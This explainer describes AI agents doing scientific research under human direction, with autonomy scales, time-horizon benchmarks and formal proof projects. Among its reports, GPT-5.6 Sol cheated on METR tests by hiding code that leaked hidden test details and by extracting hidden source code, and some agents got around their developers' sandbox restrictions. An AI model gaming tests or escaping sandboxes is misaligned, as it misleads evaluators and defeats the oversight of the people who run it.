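# Agentic research and development: AI agents carrying out scientific work under a researcher's direction

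## What agentic research and development is

Agentic research and development (agentic R&D) is research in which an AI agent carries out steps of a project while a human researcher chooses the question, sets the limits and is responsible for the result. An agent is an AI model that works toward a given goal over many steps using tools, such as a code runner, a browser or laboratory software. Agentic R&D is most advanced in machine learning and mathematics, where most of the work happens on a computer and a program can often check the result.

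*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the Zuse Institute Berlin, a research institute for mathematics and computing, that gives a fair picture of agentic research. The project started from a question about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's parameters during training. AdamW, long the dominant optimizer for language models, stores two extra numbers for every parameter, while a newer one called Muon stores only one. The researchers wanted to know whether Muon could use the spare memory to train a better model. They gave an agent this question, an existing codebase for comparing optimizers on a small language model (124 million parameters), and time on several graphics processors, then left it to work alone for more than twenty hours.

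The agent ran more than 40 experiments and recorded the goal, hypothesis, method, results and analysis of each. It reported two changes that helped. One rescales Muon's running average of past gradients before the optimizer's main computation. The other is weight decay, a standard technique for keeping parameters small, which the codebase's version of Muon lacked. Together they brought validation perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen) about 5% below plain Muon and about 8% below AdamW. The agent also went beyond its brief by testing whether the gain needed the extra memory the researchers had offered. Most of the gain did not, since a version with no extra memory still had perplexity about 4.8% below plain Muon.

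These are good results for twenty unattended hours, but they are not yet ready to publish. The agent's own literature search found three papers with closely related ideas, and the agent implemented two of those methods in the codebase for comparison. Even so, Zimmer and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee the combination is new. Every experiment used the same model architecture and dataset, and the agent's report called the new method by different names in two of its figures. The researchers present the findings as directions to build on, and they would want a deeper search for earlier work before publishing anything.

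### What an agent is made of

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To do research it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and permissions. The model and harness work in a loop. The model writes a command, say to start a training run, and the harness executes it and returns the output as text, which the model reads before writing its next command. The trace is the record of all these messages, commands and outputs, and a researcher has to read it to find out afterwards what the agent did. Zimmer and colleagues used command-line coding agents, a type of harness that can read and edit files and run programs from a terminal. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode are examples. Their makers built them for programming, but much research work is similar to programming.

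A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Over many hours that window fills up, and the harness has to shorten or clear it. Zimmer and colleagues found that the agent then lost results it had observed but not written down. Their agent therefore keeps its memory in ordinary files: the growing report, a list of open questions and unverified claims, and a version-control log that records each experiment. It rereads these at the start of a session, along with an instruction file containing the researcher's rules.

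A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can read, change or reach. In Berlin the sandbox was a container, which made the unattended run acceptable because a mistaken command would affect the container and not the machine it ran on. A sandbox reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites agents with strong hacking skills that got around the restrictions their developers had set.

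*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on AI policy, distinguishes agency, which is how much an agent can do with its tools, from autonomy, which is how long it runs without a person. The Berlin agent had a lot of both, but the two can be set separately. A program that runs unattended in the background all day but can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. The reverse is true of an agent that has a browser and a code runner but must ask its user before every step.

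### Direction, execution and judgement

A research project passes through roughly six stages: reading the literature, forming a hypothesis and a plan, running experiments, analysing the data, checking the findings and writing them up. Surveys divide these stages slightly differently. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, lists five and has no separate stage for data analysis. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists four and has no separate stage for the write-up. In practice, researchers constantly return to earlier stages. An unexpected result can send them back to the literature, rule out the hypothesis or turn out to be the interesting finding.

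Whether a project is agentic R&D depends on how the researcher and the agent divide the work, not just on whether an agent is used at any of these stages. In agentic R&D, the researcher keeps direction and scientific judgement and hands over much of the execution. Direction means choosing the question, the standard of evidence, the budget and when to stop. Scientific judgement means deciding whether a method is sound and whether a result supports a claim. Execution is the searching, coding, running, measuring, analysing and drafting that turn a chosen question into results.

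Direction and execution are harder to separate than those definitions suggest. The Berlin agent decided on its own which rescaling to try, in what order, and to look for a version without the extra memory. Pistillo and colleagues, who study how AI companies delegate their own research to agents, would count some of this as direction, because their term "direction-setting" covers which experiments to run as well as which questions to investigate. But people chose the question, the benchmark and the computing budget, and the agent worked within those choices. It seems more useful to count only choices of that kind as direction. An agent that replaces one rescaling method with another is still working on the researcher's question, but if it replaces the benchmark, the researcher gets an answer to a different question and may not notice.

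Checking is mostly execution rather than judgement. Zimmer and colleagues instruct their agent to write scripts that test its own claims, and to grade each claim as verified, partially verified or unverified. This work produces evidence, so it belongs to execution. Somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is enough, for instance whether a 5% gain on one small model supports the sentence "this optimizer is better than Muon". Zimmer and colleagues decided that it did not, at least not yet.

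Wei and colleagues describe the researcher's role as shifting from executor to strategist. The scientist decides what the work should achieve and why it matters, and the agent handles how it is done. They also expect the scientist to check the work, which the word "strategist" understates. Zimmer and colleagues list what the researcher still has to do: review intermediate results, verify correctness, decide what merits publication, confirm that the work is original, and add context and interpretation. They call this a "non-trivial amount of work".

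Judgement stays with people partly because agents are weaker at it than at other research tasks. *AutoResearch AI* (May 2026) rates existing systems as strong at searching, drafting, coding and some bounded experiments, but much weaker at validating results, rejecting bad ones and handling exceptions. This reason may not last, since models have improved quickly since then. Judgement also stays with people because somebody has to answer for the result, however skilled the agent is.

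### Chatbots, scripts and end-to-end systems

A chatbot and an agent can use the same model, so the model does not distinguish them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test: whether the system, rather than a human, selects the next action within at least one stage of the research. When a researcher pastes a broken proof into a chatbot, the chatbot makes a suggestion, and the researcher decides what to do with it, tries it and asks the next question. A coding agent asked to implement an algorithm chooses its own next steps. It reads the existing code, writes the new part, runs it, and revises it if the results do not converge as they should. Like chatbots, editor plugins that complete code fail the test, because they do not run the code they write and so cannot check whether it works.

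Fixed automation has the opposite limitation. A script can run for days without a human, but it makes only the choices its author foresaw. Machine learning has a long tradition of such automation, called AutoML, in which programs search for the best algorithm, settings or network design. People decide in advance which options the program can try and how it scores them. A sweep over the settings of the Berlin group's version of Muon could not have found the benefit of weight decay, because their codebase's version had no weight decay until the agent added it.

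Ding and colleagues identify a drawback of this flexibility. In AutoML, what the program searched for usually came with a way to check it, so a good score was reliable evidence of a good result. A language-model agent can explore far more freely, but nothing in its design guarantees that a person or program has independently checked its claims, so the researcher has to provide that check.

The most automated systems aim to cover the whole path from idea to paper. The best known is The AI Scientist (2024), which generated ideas, wrote and ran code, analysed the results, wrote a manuscript and put it through a simulated peer review. Zimmer and colleagues explicitly contrast it with their own approach, in which the researcher remains the principal investigator. The two approaches differ in intent, but less so in practice, because someone still has to check whether an end-to-end system's manuscript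 is true. That person sees the work only once it is finished. Agentic R&D lets the researcher step in earlier, since the user of a command-line agent can inspect progress, redirect the work or stop it at any moment.

Machines that choose their own experiments are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) begins the history with DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s that inferred the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. In the 2000s, King's group built the robot scientist Adam, which represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. King counts Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. Its successor Eve, described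 in 2015, screened compounds for early drug discovery and set the pattern for the "self-driving laboratory", in which each round of results determines the next round of experiments. Both robots worked in narrow domains that their builders had carefully prepared. Language models loosened that restriction. In 2023 a system called Coscientist searched documentation, ran code and performed chemistry experiments, and The AI Scientist followed a year later. By the standards of late 2026, The AI Scientist is already dated, and researchers can now get much of the same functionality by installing a general-purpose coding agent and writing it good instructions.

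### How much autonomy: the scales

Several groups have tried to grade how much an agent does before a person must make a decision. The five levels used by Zimmer and colleagues are the easiest to apply to daily work.

| Level | Name | What the AI does | What the researcher does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Classical | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Consultant | Answers questions in a chat: explanations, literature, brainstorming | Asks and evaluates |
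| 2 | Typist | Writes code and text without running anything | Thinks, reviews, decides |
| 3 | Collaborator | Implements, runs and revises one task that the researcher has described | Reviews each output, assigns the next task |
| 4 | Research associate | Works through a research plan, one experiment after another | Steers and audits |

Agentic R&D covers Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3, the agent stops after every task and the researcher decides what comes next. At Level 4, the agent works on its own for hours or days, repeating a loop of planning, running and recording experiments. The researcher occasionally checks in to read the report and adjust priorities. Zimmer and colleagues stress that these check-ins are part of Level 4, not a sign that it has failed. They recommend Level 4 when there are many possibilities to search.

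*AutoResearch AI* also has five levels, from L0 to L4, but bases them on who controls and verifies the work. L0 is "Human Only" and L1 is "Human-Led, AI-Assisted", which covers ordinary chatbot use. At L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed", AI does substantial parts of the research, such as revising code, running analyses or coordinating several steps, while people set the agenda, inspect the outputs and decide what is reliable enough to use. At L3, "AI-Led, Human-Assisted", the system coordinates large parts of the work and produces credible results without routine checks by people. At L4, "AI-Autonomous", the system doesn't need people to keep a project moving in the ordinary course of work.

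Agentic R&D is at L2. The twenty-hour run in Berlin doesn't quite fit the definition, because the agent chose which branches to continue, and at L2 people make that decision. The run still qualifies as L2 because none of the agent's findings counted as a result until the researchers had reviewed it.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has a narrower purpose, which is to provide a way to track the automation of AI research itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, modelled it on O\*NET, a database that breaks American occupations down into tasks. The paper splits the research work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates AI's role in each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1 it is an occasional convenience, and at 2 it speeds up parts of a task that a human mostly drives. Grade 3, "collaborates", means AI "doing large chunks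 under close human direction", while the human "still makes calls and stitches things together". Grade 4, "leads", means AI "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". At 5, AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

Pistillo and colleagues label these grades AL0 to AL5, for "automation level". Agentic R&D falls in AL3 ("AI collaborates") and AL4 ("AI leads"). The Berlin optimizer project clearly fits AL4, since it began with a high-level request and ended with approval by people.

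The same level number means different things on different scales, so a level quoted without its scale can mislead. On the Berlin scale, Level 4 is an agent that runs overnight under a researcher who steers and audits, and Epoch AI's grade 4 is close to that. In *AutoResearch AI*, L4 is an analytical upper bound that no current system comes near. Wei and colleagues' Level 4 is a future AI that invents new instruments and whole new scientific frameworks. The term "consultant" also varies in meaning. On the Berlin scale it refers to a chatbot, but *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer), so its consultant is a human whom a fairly independent agent asks for feedback.

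The mismatched numbers reflect a disagreement about what to measure. AI co-scientist, for example, is a system in which several agents propose, debate and rank biomedical hypotheses. Wei and colleagues place it at their Level 3, "full agentic discovery", alongside Coscientist and Robin, a system that proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug. *AutoResearch AI* places it at L2, alongside The AI Scientist. Wei and colleagues classify systems by how much of the discovery cycle they can carry out with minimal intervention. *AutoResearch AI* considers whether people still have to assess validity, novelty and reproducibility before anyone can use the output, and it explicitly states that a longer pipeline does not earn a higher level.

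The second criterion is the better guide for someone directing a project, because it describes work that person will have to do. But it is coarse, because L2 includes both an agent that repairs a script in ten minutes and one that runs 40 experiments overnight. These need very different supervision, and the Berlin scale separates them.

These grades apply to individual tasks, so one project can involve several of them. In a single week a researcher might ask a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar theorem (Level 1), have an agent implement a baseline (Level 3), let it explore variants over the weekend (Level 4), and decide without AI whether the results are worth a paper (Level 0). Zimmer and colleagues expect this kind of mixing, and note that an agent at a high level may pass subtasks to less autonomous components. Epoch AI split any task whose parts looked likely to be automated at very different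 times.

Averages over tasks can mislead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a figure for how much of the company's AI research AI performs. Pistillo and colleagues, who cite 26% of this research as AI-led in August 2026, warn that such a total can hide lines of research that AI leads entirely. Suppose a company has four lines of research of equal size. The AI-led share is 25% if agents lead every task in one line and none in the other three, but it is also 25% if they lead a quarter of the tasks in every line. In the first case, people only supervise and approve one line of research from start to finish, and the total doesn't show this. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report each type of task separately and to flag any line of research in which AI leads everything.

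An agent's autonomy level also doesn't indicate how good its work is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy on a simple, well-defined job. Evidence from research systems supports this distinction. In the corpus that Ding and colleagues examined, nine systems ran a closed loop, feeding their results back into further experiments without a human in between. Seven merely re-ran their steps mechanically, and an eighth was supported only by its authors' word. The ninth, the only one with outside validation inside its loop, predates language-model agents. The autonomy ratings are also partly a matter of judgment. Epoch AI describes its own as "quite subjective", and Ding and colleagues report that their coders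 agreed less about autonomy than about plain facts such as whether a system's code was public.

### The quarrel over the word "scientist"

Researchers disagree about what to call these systems. King uses "AI Scientist" literally, on the grounds that a machine that forms hypotheses, deduces their consequences, tests them by experiment, interprets the results and revises its beliefs is doing what scientists do. King applies the term more strictly than many others do. A model that makes valuable predictions does not qualify, and a language model that writes a research paper may not. King places three other categories below the AI Scientist: the assistant, which helps under close human direction; the agentic scientific system, which plans and executes computational research over many steps; and the self-driving laboratory. The Berlin agent would be an agentic scientific system.

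Wei and colleagues prefer the term "partner", which they reserve for systems that can go through the whole cycle of discovery with minimal intervention. They argue that at that point the AI has become a genuine collaborator in creating knowledge, while the human sets broad directions and evaluates the results.

Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that AI research agents should not be called scientists because they are tools, and nobody can hold a tool morally responsible for its contribution. For the same reason, in Pennock's view, they cannot be authors of papers, and the human scientist must oversee the agent, disclose its part in the work and answer for the outcome.

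King and Pennock disagree less than their wording suggests. King lists moral responsibility among the things in which human scientists remain superior, and calls for accountability in how people build these machines. King could therefore accept Pennock's premise that a machine cannot take on a scientist's duties and still call it a scientist, because King defines the word by a set of operations. Pennock uses it for a role that includes those duties, so even a system that performed every operation flawlessly would not qualify.

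For agentic R&D, Pennock's usage fits better. The arrangement depends on a person who makes the judgements and answers for the result. If the 5% improvement over Muon turns out to come from a bug, for example, Zimmer and colleagues will have to correct it. Calling the agent a scientist suggests that it shares this role. "Research associate", the Berlin group's name for its Level 4, carries some of the same risk because it is a human job title, though Zimmer and colleagues guard against this by insisting on who the principal investigator is. "Agent" leaves open whether the system has such a role.

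## Which research tasks agents do well and which they do badly

At the end of 2026, agents do best on research tasks whose results a program can check, such as speeding up a piece of code or proving a theorem in a formal language. On many of these they match or beat skilled people. They do worse when a person has to judge the quality of the work, as in designing a new test for AI models, though they are improving there too. The evidence comes from benchmarks, from AI companies' records of real research work, and from researchers who rated the agents they had used.

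### Time horizons

The most widely quoted benchmark result is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They wanted a unit with a plain meaning, since a reader can't tell from a score of 70% on an ordinary benchmark what the model could do at work.

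To estimate a horizon, METR first works out how long each task in its suite takes a human expert, usually by timing people who attempt it. The model then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, the model completes 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of tasks four times as long as its horizon.

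The original suite combined two sets of software and machine-learning research tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 shorter ones. It had few long tasks, so estimates for the strongest models were imprecise. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results.

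METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses much longer tasks. It reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

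METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. It based this judgement mainly on an optimisation task called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with information from Anthropic. The task is a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Speed is easy to measure, and an entrant can try one change after another. METR still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though it was uncertain.

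The November update also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's researchers grade the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and that a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". These two findings partly conflict. Perhaps the best designs now come close to what METR would accept, but are still not ones its staff would use. Either way, models are much further behind people here than in coding.

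In the other judgement task, models score philosophical arguments, and they fell short of human performance. METR (2026) had included a similar test, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5, using a dataset of rated arguments. The answer key for such a test is the raters' own judgement, so a model can lose marks for disagreeing with them even where they are wrong. This makes the result weaker evidence than a failed program would be. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

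METR saw a related weakness in Mythos 5. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Such choices matter more in research than coding mistakes do, because an agent that optimises the wrong measure can produce a useless result even if it does everything else correctly.

### What a horizon leaves out

A 27-hour horizon means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though the agent may finish them in far less time. Because it fails on the other half, a researcher cannot safely hand over just any task of that length. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks that would take a person just under seven hours.

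The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't always bring the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's earlier suite of 228 tasks, with results from 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, though the assumption held fairly well elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons looks less impressive as a result, but today's models have horizons well beyond 30 minutes.

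The human times are uncertain too. METR's usual method averages the times of people who succeeded and ignores those who failed, and where nobody succeeded it relies on an estimate. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short, and the doubling time could be wrong as well.

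Cheating can also distort estimates of a model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Researchers who give an agent a test to pass have the same problem, because the agent may pass by cheating.

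Finally, a horizon applies only to a particular kind of task. In January 2026 METR (2026) noted that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon was about two minutes. These figures describe older models, but the gaps are large enough to make it risky to apply a software horizon to, say, laboratory work. Even within software, a task's length does not always predict how well a model will do. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

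### Agents on real research work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, so records of everyday research are a useful comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes estimates of how often coding agents completed tasks from the company's own researchers without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a trained model for its users.

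The contrast shows that agents can't be described simply as good at coding. Monitoring means comparing a stream of numbers with known signs of trouble, while serving code has to be correct, fast and compatible with the company's existing systems. The 79% figure also depends on how often training runs go wrong. An agent presumably succeeds when it reports no problem on a healthy run, so a high average could hide poor performance on the runs that do go wrong.

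Success also falls with the length of the task, and it has risen quickly over time:

| Estimated human effort | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a given success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, while at METR's rate it would have doubled about twice. OpenAI warns that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Researchers who learn what an agent is good at will stop giving it hopeless tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the model stayed the same, but they may also start giving it more ambitious ones, which would lower it.

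If agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, they probably succeed half the time on tasks of around two or three hours, far below 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, using METR horizons estimated from models' scores on a broader index of capabilities. These estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

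Naam's ratios compare an extrapolation with a measurement, so their exact size means little. The gap itself is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. The definition of success may explain part of the gap. If a researcher redirects an agent after an hour, OpenAI's measure counts that as a failure to work unaided, even though the work may still get done faster than it would have without the agent. The human times probably explain part of it too. An employee who knows a codebase needs less time for a task than an outsider would, so a "three-hour task" inside OpenAI may contain more work than a three-hour task on a benchmark.

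The internal figures are the better guide to how often an agent will need help on a project, but a poor guide to how useful it is. Asked hypothetically, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep frontier coding agents. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, but this answer makes sense because an agent that fails half the time can still save a great deal of work if its failures are easy to spot.

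A much smaller study covers a wider range of research tasks. The ZGCM Team's *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how researchers at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence trained a language model with 7.4 billion parameters from scratch, using agents at every stage from data processing to deployment. Nine core contributors then rated the agents' autonomy in 11 categories of task. They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment, and lower ratings to architecture and the design of learning algorithms because these still depended more on human judgement and direction.

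These ratings measure how independently the agents worked, not whether they got things right. The raters had built the workflow they were rating. The 99 ratings also came from nine colleagues on one project, which makes them much weaker evidence than 99 separate observations. Still, the ranking agrees with OpenAI's findings on monitoring and METR's on judgement.

This pattern also resembles how frontier AI companies divide the work. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public evidence that these companies are close to handing over all the execution of AI research to agents, while people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions. Anthropic's model Claude now writes more than 90% of the code the company merges into its codebase. But what a company hands over is only indirect evidence of what agents do well. A company may still have people decide whether to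 release a model because a mistake would be serious, even if an agent would usually decide correctly.

### Four properties of a task

How well agents do a research task depends mostly on how easily someone can check the result, how quickly feedback comes, how much unwritten context the task needs, and how much it differs from known work.

Easy checking helps both while a model is being trained and while an agent is working. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good scores. This requires a huge number of scores, so it works best where a program can supply them. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models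 have no external tools, but it had too little early data on that benchmark to be confident. Pistillo and colleagues likewise cite METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) for faster progress specifically on well-specified tasks. When an agent is working, an easy check lets it test an attempt, discard it and try again.

An easy-to-run check is helpful only if it measures the right thing. GPT-5.6 Sol's exploits worked because METR's tests were programs, which can have flaws. An agent can make hundreds of attempts against a flawed test, and each attempt is another chance to find the flaw.

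Feedback can be slow even when a result is easy to check. Anyone can read off the final loss of a large training run (its average prediction error), but the run may take weeks. The Berlin agent ran so many experiments in one unattended run because each one used a small model. The ZGCM team likewise chose its mixture of training data by testing mixtures on a model with 0.3 billion parameters and about 30 billion tokens (fragments of words), then trained the full model on more than four trillion. Small trials give an agent quick feedback, but it cannot tell from the trials alone whether the result will hold at full size.

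Unwritten context is what an experienced colleague knows but the project's files don't contain, such as which dataset the group no longer trusts. Benchmark tasks mostly don't require it, since the people METR times have to be able to attempt a task from its description. Even so, METR found that Mythos 5 occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions in difficult tasks. Missing context is probably a large part of why agents do worse on OpenAI's internal work than on benchmarks. The ZGCM team wrote more of this context down. Its agents shared a harness containing researchers' notes on the project, tested scripts, established workflows and lessons from earlier debugging.

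Distance from known work matters because a model learns from what people have already written. The farther a task is from that material, the fewer examples the agent has to imitate and the fewer known results it has to compare with its own. One of the ZGCM team's architecture decisions illustrates this. Language models contain attention layers, which draw on earlier text. A full attention layer can use all of it, while a "sliding-window" layer uses only the most recent part and needs less computation. The team compared different proportions of the two in trials of 10 billion tokens. Three sliding-window layers for every full one gave the lowest loss, 1.92, but the team chose five for every full one, which gave 1.93 and ran faster.

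An agent could have run all of those trials. It was harder to decide that the extra speed was worth a slightly higher loss, and that a short trial was a good enough guide to a training run about 400 times as long. Google's Gemma 3 had already used the five-to-one ratio in a large model, which made the decision safer. The same trial would have been much weaker evidence for a completely new type of layer, with no such precedent.

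The four properties often occur together. Evaluation design, for example, scores badly on all of them. No program can check whether a new evaluation is good, its flaws may take months to emerge, the designer has to know what METR's researchers need, and a design that closely copies an existing one is of little use. None of the measurements above varies one property while holding the others fixed, so they can't show which matters most. The results on OpenAI's serving code do suggest that easy checking isn't enough for agents to do well, since they failed at three-quarters of those tasks even though a programmer can test such code, at least in part.

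### Formal proof

Formal proof is the clearest example of a task that suits agents. In a proof checker such as Lean, a mathematician writes both the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and the checker tests whether every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. It rejects any wrong step, usually quickly, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but his proof relies on so much modern mathematics that translating it into the proof language Lean was a major undertaking. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents working under one researcher completed the translation in 11 days.

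The company Axiom Math followed in October with the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by the company's staff produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

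Both projects score well on all four properties. Checking was automatic and feedback was fast. Most of the context was in print, although the agents had to fill in steps that published proofs skip because experts find them obvious. People had already proved both theorems, so each was known to be provable and the agents had a rough outline to follow. The checker also let dozens of agents work at once. A long proof breaks up into thousands of smaller results, called lemmas, and once the checker has accepted a lemma, any other agent can build on it without having to trust whoever wrote it.

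Distance from known work should matter less here than in other fields, because the checker can verify a new proof as easily as an old one. An agent working on an open problem gets less guidance, but it can still find out whether it has succeeded. Most experimental science has no comparable check, so a surprising result may be either a discovery or a mistake.

The checker cannot establish whether the formal statement is the one people meant. Suppose someone formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and accidentally added the condition that a is greater than c. The theorem would then be trivially true, because aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a proof of a few lines, which would be valid but would prove the wrong theorem. Definitions can mislead in subtler ways. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula with a subtraction in it may not mean what it would in ordinary mathematics.

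A person can check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading one line. The classification of finite simple groups requires much more care. Every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, and the formal statement has to define all of these correctly. If the definition of one exceptional group were wrong, the checker could certify a theorem about a different list of groups. A person also has to check what the proof assumes, because Lean allows an author to add an assumption without proving it, though it will list such assumptions on request. These checks take far less work than reading 15,000 pages of proof, but they require someone who knows the subject.

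### Fifty steps in a row

Most research has no proof checker to catch errors at each step, and over a long run even an agent that rarely makes errors is likely to make at least one. Suppose a project takes 50 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the errors are independent, and any error goes unrepaired and ruins the result. The chance that the whole run succeeds is then 0.98^50, or about 36%.

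Real agents do repair some of their errors. A program crashes, the agent reads the error message and fixes the bug. If the agent catches and repairs a share c of its errors, the chance that a step leaves a lasting error falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 − c), and the chance that the run succeeds becomes:

P(run succeeds) = (1 − 0.02 × (1 − c))^50

| Errors caught and repaired | Lasting errors per step | Chance that 50 steps succeed | Number of steps completed half the time |
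|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% | 34 |
| Half | 1% | 61% | 69 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 82% | 173 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95% | 693 |

The last column gives the time horizon in steps. An agent that learns to catch 80% of its errors can handle runs about five times as long, even if it makes just as many errors as before. This may be one reason horizons have grown so quickly on checkable tasks, where an agent has good ways to notice errors.

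Better self-correction also changes which failures reach the researcher. Without it, many failed runs are obviously broken. With an 80% repair rate, only 18% of runs fail, but these failures come from errors the agent did not notice, so their reports will probably look much like those of successful runs.

A reliable check on the final result also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. If each run has a 36% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 90%, and the researcher can use the check to find it. Without a check, the researcher has no easy way to choose among the five answers.

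The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that misunderstands the question at the start will carry the misunderstanding into every later step, including its own checks. If this happens in one run out of ten, the agent with the 80% repair rate succeeds about 74% of the time instead of 82%, and no improvement in repairing individual steps can raise its success rate above 90%. Running it five times may not help either if the instructions are ambiguous and it misreads them the same way each time.

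## Turning a research question into instructions for an agent

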